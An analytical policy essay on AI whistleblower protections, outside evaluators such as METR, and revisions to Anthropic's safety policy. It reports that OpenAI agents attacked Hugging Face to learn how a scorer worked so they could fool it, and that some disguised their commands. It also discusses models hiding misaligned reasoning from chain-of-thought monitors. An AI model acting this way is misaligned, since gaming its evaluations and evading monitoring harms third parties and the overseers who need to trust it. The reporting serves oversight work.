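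That is a high threshold. An employee who foresaw that OpenAI's models would break into Hugging Face would have predicted an autonomous cyberattack, but not necessarily one that would do a billion dollars of damage. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would fall short, and that hundreds of deaths in separate incidents might too.

The late amendments mostly changed who could make such a report. The March 2025 version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), defined "employee" to include corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the relevant risks. The final law protects only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written days after the amendments of 5 September, lists the removal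 of contractors among several concessions to opponents.

Two early supporters, the whistleblower group The Signals Network and the campaign group Oakland Privacy, told the Public Press that they regretted the narrowing. An expert panel appointed by Governor Newsom had recommended protecting contractors and third parties as well as employees. Excluding these groups is a serious weakness, because AI companies often hire contractors to find a model's flaws by attacking it, and a contractor may be the first to find one.

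A covered employee can report a catastrophic danger before anything happens and needs only reasonable cause to believe in it. Any employee can also report a violation of the law before it has hurt anyone. The Public Press is therefore too pessimistic in reporting that, except for predicted catastrophes, employees are protected only after someone has been hurt. Most types of "critical safety incident" do require actual harm, but that term determines which staff are covered and what companies must tell the state. The amendments also broadened the bill in at least one respect by lowering the threshold, which the March version had set at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries.

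It is unclear how many people count as covered employees, and a court may have to decide. LawAI thinks the phrase could include everyone who works on information security, or only the part of a safety team that handles catastrophic risks. Ganz and Koch argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that the protections look inadequate as written, but that a generous interpretation by the state could make them adequate.

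SB 53 also helps staff outside this group indirectly. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Breaking a published safety promise can therefore be illegal, and California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports it to the government or a superior. This may be more useful to ordinary staff than the clause on catastrophic danger, but it depends on what the company has promised. For example, missing one of the non-binding goals in Anthropic's safety roadmap is probably not a violation.

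Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates on each report. Every quarter they must share the reports and their responses with officers and directors, except those accused of wrongdoing. OpenAI's own policy offers no direct route to the board's safety committee, so the quarterly requirement could bring its directors concerns they would otherwise never hear. However, LawAI notes that the law does not explicitly stop a company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter.

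SB 53 is weaker on what happens after a report. The attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger is not illegal. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation, or 0.002 per cent of $500 million. A lawsuit is the larger threat, and courts deciding whether to grant a temporary order must consider whether retaliation would frighten other employees into silence.

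### The federal bill

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover more of what existing law leaves out. It would protect people who report a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. Contractors and former employees would have the same rights as current staff. No contract could waive these rights, and a company could not force a whistleblower into private arbitration.

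Under the bill, an employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor and could sue in federal court if the Secretary made no final decision within 180 days. The bill provides for double back pay, so an engineer on $300,000 a year who spent a year out of work could receive $600,000 plus interest. That would deter a company more than California's fine does, though a frontier company could still easily afford it.

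The bill is still a proposal. Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator, introduced it on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. In June 2026, *S. 1792* (2026), a page on the legislative tracker LegisLetter, still listed the bill's latest action as its referral to a Senate committee on the day it was introduced. The bill had not advanced even though 22 groups had written to the committee's chairman in its favour, according to the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

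In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that industry groups were still trying to add other measures to the defence bill in early November. A separate bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also contains whistleblower protections.

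The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before a new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will then take over the majority, according to *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026). The bill's sponsors come from both parties, so they could reintroduce it, but they would have to start again in committee.

### The European Union

The EU also protects people who report legal breaches, but its AI Act makes more kinds of dangerous conduct a breach. Companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them and reduce "systemic risks", which include loss of control. An employee who thinks a company has neglected such a risk can therefore often point to a legal duty it has failed to meet.

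In November 2025, the European Commission opened a channel for reporting to its AI Office, which supervises these companies. Employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies can use it (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can report anonymously in any official EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*).

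The channel opened eight months before legal protection for its users began on 2 August 2026. Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* pointed out that staff who used it before then risked retaliation. However, Pingen notes that existing EU law already protected some reports about product safety, consumer protection, privacy and information security.

The Directive is broader than American law in two other ways. It can protect relatives and colleagues who might suffer for someone else's report, which matters in AI because couples often both work in the industry. It also protects people who go public when official channels have failed or when there is reason to fear an imminent danger to the public. SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even in an emergency. But an American employee of an American company would gain little from the Directive, because she would normally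 have to challenge her dismissal under American law.

### An engineer tells an outside evaluator

Suppose a mid-level engineer on a product team, not the safety team, learns that her company released a model without testing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. She tells an acquaintance at an outside organisation that evaluates the company's models, because he will understand what the missing test means. The company finds out and fires her.

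She is probably unprotected in California. A private evaluator is not a government agency, her superior or a colleague, and as a product engineer she is probably not a covered employee. Had she told the attorney general or her manager, the general law would have protected her if she reasonably believed that the company's published framework required the test, or if the company had claimed to have run it. If the company had neither promised the test nor claimed to have run it, the law would have protected her only if she were a covered employee with reason to fear a catastrophe.

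She would probably lose under the federal bill too, but she would have an argument. The bill protects reports to "another individual working for the employer" who has authority to investigate or address the problem. An evaluator might qualify if the company had hired them and given them that authority, but an independent evaluator who only had access probably would not. She could safely have told a member of Congress if she reasonably believed that the missing test created a substantial and specific danger.

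If she works in the company's Dublin office, the EU Directive protects reports she makes through the company's own channel or to a public authority. A report to a private evaluator is therefore protected only if the company has appointed the evaluator to receive reports. She could have used the AI Office's anonymous tool instead. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may file a complaint, so the evaluator could also file one itself. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* requires complainants to identify themselves, however, and the company might guess who had told the evaluator.

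Whom she tells therefore matters more than how good her evidence is. Even if she reported to an authority first and then told the evaluator, the company could say that it dismissed her for the second disclosure, which is unprotected. SB 53 also does not protect evaluation organisations from retaliation, such as losing access to a company's models.

### The case for limits

Companies have good reasons to want whistleblowers limited to a short list of recipients. A training method can be worth billions of dollars, and a single leak can give it to a competitor. A report about weak security may help a thief find the weakness. Unfounded reports also take up investigators' time and can damage the reputations of people who have done nothing wrong.

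Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, defended the bill's limits on whistleblower protection. He told the Public Press that if too many people were protected, many more might use the protection unfairly against companies. He wanted to protect the public while taking companies' fears for their trade secrets seriously.

This argument supports limiting who hears a report more than limiting who may make one. SB 53 does not protect anyone for giving secrets to a newspaper, and including contractors would not have changed that. It would have let them speak to the attorney general. Whistleblower reports to the attorney general are exempt from public-records requests, and the attorney general must strongly consider trade secrets and security before passing them on. The safety staff whom the law covers already handle some of the most sensitive information in the company.

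Other laws already allow confidential reporting of trade secrets. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law. That immunity doesn't clearly cover reports of a danger that is legal.

SB 53 and the federal bill require a reasonable belief, so an employee who invents a danger, or has no sensible basis for suspecting one, has no claim under either. Some reports will still be honest mistakes, and some of those will be expensive to investigate. Requiring employees to wait until they are certain would prevent many of these mistakes, but it would also delay warnings about rare events that nobody can predict with certainty.

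The case for leaving private evaluators off the list of protected recipients is stronger, because their security and independence vary. Lawmakers could protect reports to evaluators that meet a set standard. California's SB 813 already provides for certifying evaluators, but certification alone does not protect the people who report to them.

### The campaign to publish company policies

These laws rely heavily on companies' own reporting channels, which outsiders can't judge if the rules are secret. In 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative, founded by Karl Koch, began campaigning for frontier companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. It also wanted evidence of how the systems worked in practice, such as the number of reports and their outcomes.

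OpenAI had already published its whistleblowing policy in 2024, after the scandal over its exit agreements, so the campaign cannot be credited with that. Anthropic published part of its policy in December 2025, and xAI kept its policy private.

Anthropic did at least part of what the campaigners had asked when it published its whistleblowing policy. SB 53 took effect a few weeks later, on 1 January 2026, shortly before OpenAI expanded its own policy. Both companies had to prepare for the law's internal reporting duties regardless of the campaign. But the law requires a company to explain whistleblower rights to covered employees, not to publish its policy, so the campaign may have had more influence on Anthropic's decision to publish.

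It is less clear how well staff know these channels. The Initiative's evidence of ignorance and distrust among AI employees does not include a rate for each company. Under SB 53, a company can meet its duty to inform covered staff by displaying a notice at work and making sure that new and remote staff receive an equivalent one, or by sending a written notice every year and having each person acknowledge it. An acknowledgement proves only that someone received the notice. A better survey would ask employees to identify who would read their report, and to say whether that person could be involved in the decision they were questioning and whether they would expect to keep their own job after reporting.

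From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish anonymised totals of the reports the office has reviewed from covered employees. The totals alone won't show whether a low number means that companies were dealing with concerns themselves or that employees were afraid to report them.

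## Outside evaluators with access to the company

An employee who reports a danger may lose their job for it, and the law protects only some of those who report. Third-party evaluators such as METR, whom the company can't fire, can examine some of the same evidence, but only as long as the company gives them access.

An outside evaluator sees models and documents that outsiders normally can't, and the company gets an assessment that the public is more likely to believe than its own. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It therefore shows the material to evaluators, who publish their conclusions and what evidence they can. Readers have to take part of the argument on trust, so they need to know what the contract lets the evaluator publish.

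OpenAI says it has let outside teams test early versions of its models before release since GPT-4. Apollo Research, a group that tests whether models scheme against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that examining a model shortly before release is not enough. A model can do serious damage inside the company long before then, as OpenAI's models did in July. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Good behaviour in a test may prove little if the model recognises that it is being tested. Evaluators embedded in the company could also examine the earlier stages and the procedures.

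### Terms of the contract

Seven terms largely determine how much an evaluator can find out and tell the public:

- Scope: the models, dates and questions that the evaluator may examine.
- Access to staff and records: documents contain what the company chose to write down, and employees can often point out what is missing.
- Veto: a right to stop the evaluator from publishing at all.
- Redaction: a right to remove passages. This does less harm if the evaluator may tell readers that something important is missing.
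- Delay: a right to hold a report back, perhaps until the company has replaced the model.
- Payment: an evaluator that lives on a company's fees has a reason to please it. METR takes no payment for these assessments but accepts free use of the models.
- Ending the arrangement: a company that can withdraw access at will has some influence over the evaluator even without a veto.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

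Anthropic has published several reports arguing that its models pose little risk of sabotage, by which it means autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR began reviewing the report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 in August 2025. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), published that October, METR agreed that the risk was low but disputed parts of the reasoning. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Some issues in the published version were new, so the drop in the totals probably understates how many Anthropic had resolved.

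METR's most useful correction concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Developers read this text for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing such things down, the model may learn to leave them out and misbehave anyway. METR asked how much pressure of this kind Anthropic had applied, and Anthropic answered that it was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic seems not to have known this itself, so METR could hardly have found the mistake by reading the finished report.

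METR still thought that Opus 4 might be able to hide misaligned goals by not writing about them. To check Anthropic's written answers, METR wanted private interviews with staff who had not seen them, but it had managed only one by the time it published. That employee's account broadly matched the answers. METR also asked whether anyone had blown the whistle over the report, and Anthropic said it had received no reports of breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy related to sabotage.

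The next review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February, and Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March. METR then dropped two significant and six minor objections. One of these was to Anthropic's argument that dangerous goals would come mainly from reinforcement learning. METR had argued that they could also arise in pretraining or when a model learns from examples of good answers.

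METR maintained its criticism of a staff survey that was Anthropic's main evidence that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher. None of the 16 employees surveyed thought this possible within three months, even with better tools. At first, three had called it likely and two had said it was already possible, but they changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR worried that the follow-up had put pressure on them.

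METR returned to the survey that spring in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). It learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic could not accurately say that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold. METR expected Anthropic to correct the wording. The survey's lowest possible answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so fifteen people who each put the chance at 40 per cent would have produced the same result as fifteen who put it at zero. METR called the report's evidence inadequate but agreed that the risk was very low for other reasons, including its own tests and months of public use without signs of trouble.

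Anthropic could have vetoed both of METR's 2026 reviews, but it let METR publish them. METR hoped that in future Anthropic would only be able to redact parts of a review. METR reworded one minor point in the March review to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. Anthropic redacted nothing from the later review.

The reviews improved Anthropic's reasoning and, in the case of the chain of thought, its knowledge of its own models. There is no sign that they changed any release decision, and Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks when METR finished the March review. Outsiders could later check whether Anthropic followed some of METR's recommendations, such as extending its monitoring of Claude Code, its programming tool, from 10 per cent of activity to nearly all of it.

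### The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate (Fortune, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood published their findings on 26 August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

The evaluators spent six days at OpenAI, and OpenAI limited their inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July. They did not examine earlier incidents in training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, or the company's planned fixes. They had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them extremely long. They used AI agents for much of the analysis and described those agents as often unreliable.

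The investigators concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Many of these agents had impossible tasks and were looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators checked, agents disguised some of their commands.

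OpenAI at first planned a two-day visit. METR then raised questions about how the company had assembled its data, and OpenAI invited the team back to clear them up. When METR's second private report noted that the data were incomplete, OpenAI supplied a fuller set of transcripts and invited the team a third time. In this case criticism led to more access. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also credits the outside assessment with informing the company's own analysis. METR did not see that document before publication and did not check its claims.

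Under the contract, OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the public version. It allowed only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, although METR's private report had contained more than 100. The investigators paraphrased some of the others and stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

Outsiders still needed to know why training had produced agents that behaved this way. According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. Investigators could search training data for similar behaviour. In the most thorough inquiries, they would also remove parts of the data to see whether the behaviour changed. A company would have to give them much more access than OpenAI gave in August.

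### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Amodei promised access in September, and on 15 October Anthropic announced that METR staff had started work under the new arrangement. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). But it can require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

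In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how models behave, and Goodfire is a company that studies their inner workings. The table compares the two programmes, using details from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

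| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its assessors |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six METR staff; Amodei promised continuing access | Apollo Research: six people for four months. Transluce: six weeks from early December |
| Scope | Anthropic's models and safety practices | Separate for each assessor. Apollo Research looks for models that subvert human control; Transluce reviews OpenAI's own alignment tests |
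| Access | "Employee-like", with internal tools, company equipment and workspace | Selected models and records; Transluce can ask for more, and OpenAI decides |
| Veto | None over METR's conclusions | Transluce controls its report but can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Redaction and delay | Anthropic can require redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
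| Payment | None; Anthropic supplied free use of its models for METR's first assessment | None for Transluce; OpenAI covers computing costs |

Altman had promised evaluators the same kind of access as Anthropic's. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee approaches Apollo Research's team and OpenAI has not approved that employee in advance, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. A worried employee is unlikely to speak freely on those terms.

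OpenAI replied that the industry does not yet have standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to more staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but thought the programme fell short of Altman's promise. He noted that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention that promise.

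The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious limit. OpenAI says the model that mainly drove the Hugging Face attack was an internal research prototype it never meant to release. If Transluce found similar behaviour in such a model, it could not tell the public.

Transluce will give its full, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board and can take disputes there directly, which OpenAI's own employees can't do. It will also publish which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

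### The first report from inside Anthropic

METR published its first results from the Anthropic arrangement on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people had worked at Anthropic since 12 August and held about fifteen interviews. The team started a month before Amodei's promise, which is further evidence that Anthropic was already moving in this direction when Jacob Coxon resigned.

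In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called the estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The report opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster.

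So METR could publish its conclusion but not most of its best reasons. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis or weigh the missing evidence for themselves, though METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's reason is still strong, because an assessment prompted by fears that AI is advancing too quickly would be counterproductive if other companies learned from it how to speed up.

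METR's access also revealed details that were missing from Anthropic's public documents. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

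A British parliamentary committee then asked Anthropic for the full report. Anthropic declined, citing the same competitive concern. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, asked in a letter of 4 December to see it in confidence by 11 December (Byrne, 2026, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). His request is a reasonable compromise if the committee can keep the material secure, because elected representatives could check the evidence without giving it to Anthropic's competitors.

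### Whether evaluators soften their criticism

An evaluator that angers a company may lose its access. It can also persuade itself that a milder report now will let it do more good next year. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the standards that apply to accountants.

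The best evidence for this worry comes from METR, in a footnote to the Hugging Face report. Its investigators wrote that they depended on good relations with companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They added that "these considerations impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction. OpenAI's comments also led them to change some of the report's emphasis and tone, but they stood by their substantive conclusions.

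METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in all three reviews, but this says little about whether METR was independent or timid, since either kind of evaluator would have agreed if the risk really was low. METR also told readers that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, corrected the company's account of its own survey and put the notice about redactions at the top of its November report. These choices are better evidence of independence, because a timid evaluator would probably have made none of them. The record so far therefore suggests that dependence affects tone and emphasis more than conclusions, although METR has not yet had to tell a company that a model was too dangerous to release.

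A two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that it matters who chooses the auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published the results in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. METR takes no fee, so it avoids part of this problem, but Anthropic and OpenAI still decide whom to admit.

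Evaluators have tried to protect themselves mainly through disclosure. Apollo Research insisted on the right to describe the limits of its work at OpenAI, and Transluce will document its working conditions under a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum. Readers can then discount a report whose evaluators saw too little, though disclosure doesn't give evaluators more access. Evaluators can also work with several companies at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). An evaluator with four such relationships depends less on each one, and a company that refuses to take part is easier to notice.

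California has gone further with SB 813, its law on certifying evaluators. Certification could answer some of Gyges' objections if the state requires enough expertise and limits personal and financial ties to the companies. But a company could still choose the most lenient certified evaluator, or refuse to let any of them in. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal powers to demand records, while OpenAI's assessors have to ask for them. The assessors also lost a point of contact when OpenAI dismissed the employee who dealt with METR. To copy the Gujarat reform, a state would have to assign evaluators itself and require companies to let them in.

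## Checking companies against their published safety promises

Outside evaluators need a company's permission to do their work, but anyone can read what the company has published. A critic takes a promise, such as a pledge to publish safety test results with every major model, compares it with the company's later conduct or the next version of the same document, and criticizes any gap. Companies find this criticism awkward to dismiss because they chose the standard themselves. But the method works only if the promise is specific enough to break and outsiders can see whether the company kept it.

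Most of these promises are in safety frameworks. METR proposed such documents in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published one. The Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute do much of the checking, together with two others:

- AI Lab Watch is a website on which Zach Stein-Perlman compares how companies try to prevent catastrophes. He last updated it in September 2025.
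- SaferAI, a nonprofit, scores the frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) describe its 65 weighted criteria, which cover how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. In its mid-2025 ratings Anthropic came first with 35 per cent, and no company did better than "weak".

### How one index works

For the summer 2026 edition of its twice-yearly *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sent out a 35-question survey, which five companies answered. It sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven outside experts, all volunteers, then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best, each choosing how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

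| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | F |
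| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F | F |

Small differences in these grades mean little. A C+ starts at 2.3 and a B- at 2.7, so OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 and Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04. The Institute had added indicators on safety incidents and military use since the winter, and one reviewer was new, so some grades may have fallen because the assessment got harder.

The Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report and has to assume they are truthful. It keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. The Institute also organised an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, and one of its 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed that call. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, runs the advocacy group Encode. That indicator alone can't explain the gap between Anthropic's and Mistral's grades, but it gives a company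 an easy excuse to ignore a bad grade.

The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement. Anthropic's pledge is the best documented of the four.

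### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023) defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each of which paired dangerous abilities with the safeguards they required. For example, if a model might help an amateur make a biological weapon, Anthropic needed ASL-3 protections against misuse and theft. If a model gained such abilities before the safeguards were in place, the company had to stop. Mowshowitz quotes the central sentence in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026): "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

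Anthropic's promise always had an exception, which became broader over time. Williams and Freund, two researchers at the think tank GovAI, write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, the company could loosen them if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

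The October 2024 version also softened one of the triggers. A model able to copy itself and survive without human help would lead to more tests and faster preparation, rather than automatically requiring stronger safeguards as it would have under the first version.

### The last-minute change of May 2025

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security rules. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an article from that month, reports that evaluators had found the model might help novices build bioweapons.

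ASL-3 security had included protection against employees stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The new version made an exception for employees with access to "systems that process model weights". Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected soon after the release. He couldn't tell how many people the exception covered, but thought it might be a large share of the technical staff.

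Anthropic called the change minor and argued that model theft added little to the danger from amateurs. Greenblatt answered that thieves might want a valuable model for other reasons and then spread it. He also argued that the same security had to be enough until models reached the next level, by which time they might be greatly speeding up AI research.

The timing troubled Greenblatt more. He suspected that Anthropic did not meet the old rule, because otherwise it had little reason to change it days before it took effect. He allowed for innocent explanations, such as temporary security measures that met the old standard but were too burdensome to keep. One commenter replied that a company learns more about a risk as it gets closer, and may honestly conclude that a weaker standard is enough. Greenblatt agreed that this could happen. But a last-minute change leaves outsiders no time to respond,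 so he wanted companies to treat it as bad practice unless they could explain it.

Some later evidence supports Greenblatt's suspicion. In February 2026 Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who worked on the policy, wrote that colleagues had disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought it should stop even skilled employees with authorised access, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. His account suggests that Anthropic could not have met the stricter reading, though it doesn't prove that the company ever broke the rule. Greenblatt gave Anthropic credit for publishing a comparison of the two versions, and thought other companies' security commitments were worse.

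### Version 3

Anthropic replaced much of the policy on 24 February 2026. The table shows the main changes, based on Anthropic's new text and the comparison by Williams and Freund.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause or delay whenever safeguards fall short | Delay only in two situations defined by what competitors do |
| Current ASL-3 protections | Required | Kept, whatever competitors do |
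| Security against state hackers | Required at a later level | Recommended to the whole industry |
| Model able to replace an entry-level researcher | Anthropic must explain how it has made the risks acceptable | No such duty; the threshold is now a model that could double the pace of progress |
| Future safeguards | Set two levels ahead | A roadmap of non-binding goals |
| Public reporting | Mostly about individual models | A Risk Report every three to six months, including some models used only inside the company |

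Critics had expected some of this. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, written while the older policy was in force, predicted that companies would probably abandon their plans for strong security because of the cost.

Anthropic's main justification was that pausing alone would let less careful rivals set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports Jared Kaplan's remark that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". He denied that the change was a U-turn. Anthropic was not the first to think about risk this way. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* found that six companies' frameworks, including those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, took account of how dangerous competitors' models were.

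Karnofsky gave a fuller defence. He had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, so his family has a large stake in the company's success.

He argued that the old policy set goals Anthropic could not reach. Its higher levels required protection against state hackers, and he saw no way to achieve that within about two years without pausing, possibly for years. This also distorted the company's judgement of its own models. Declaring that a model had crossed the next threshold might force a ruinous pause, so staff felt great pressure to find that it had not. He had felt this pressure himself, though he didn't think staff had made unreasonable decisions.

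Karnofsky also doubted that a pause would persuade anyone. Anthropic had switched on ASL-3 protections because it could no longer show that the risk was low. Nine months later, after an expensive trial, it still couldn't show that the risk was high. A company that stopped when the evidence was this unclear might seem to be raising a false alarm.

He still thought the old policy had achieved something. Protecting Claude against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards) took work from many departments with other priorities, and he believed Anthropic would not have managed it without a public goal. He expected the embarrassment of missing a goal to keep motivating staff even without the threat of a pause.

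### How outside experts responded

Chris Painter of METR took the rewrite as evidence that methods for assessing and reducing risk were falling behind the models. He liked the emphasis on public risk reports but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single event sets off an alarm. Crossing a fixed threshold had been meant to set off that alarm.

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but later came to accept it. They thought Anthropic could keep the promise and pause, keep the promise but use the exception when the time came, or drop the promise openly and offer something else. They preferred the last, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. But they criticised Anthropic for letting itself set the goals, judge its own progress and choose most of the redactions. It could have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety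 goals, or required the board to approve the release of its most capable models. They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new reports.

Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep the old promises, but argued that it should face consequences for breaking them. He wanted its employees to stop using the word "committed" about anything in the policy. He thought "intending" was accurate, because Anthropic had shown that it would withdraw a commitment when its plans changed.

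### A broken promise or a bad policy

Whether a company kept its promises is a separate question from whether its policy is good. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong criticized Anthropic over version 3 of its safety policy only for breaking its promises. He thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people who break promises should still be held accountable.

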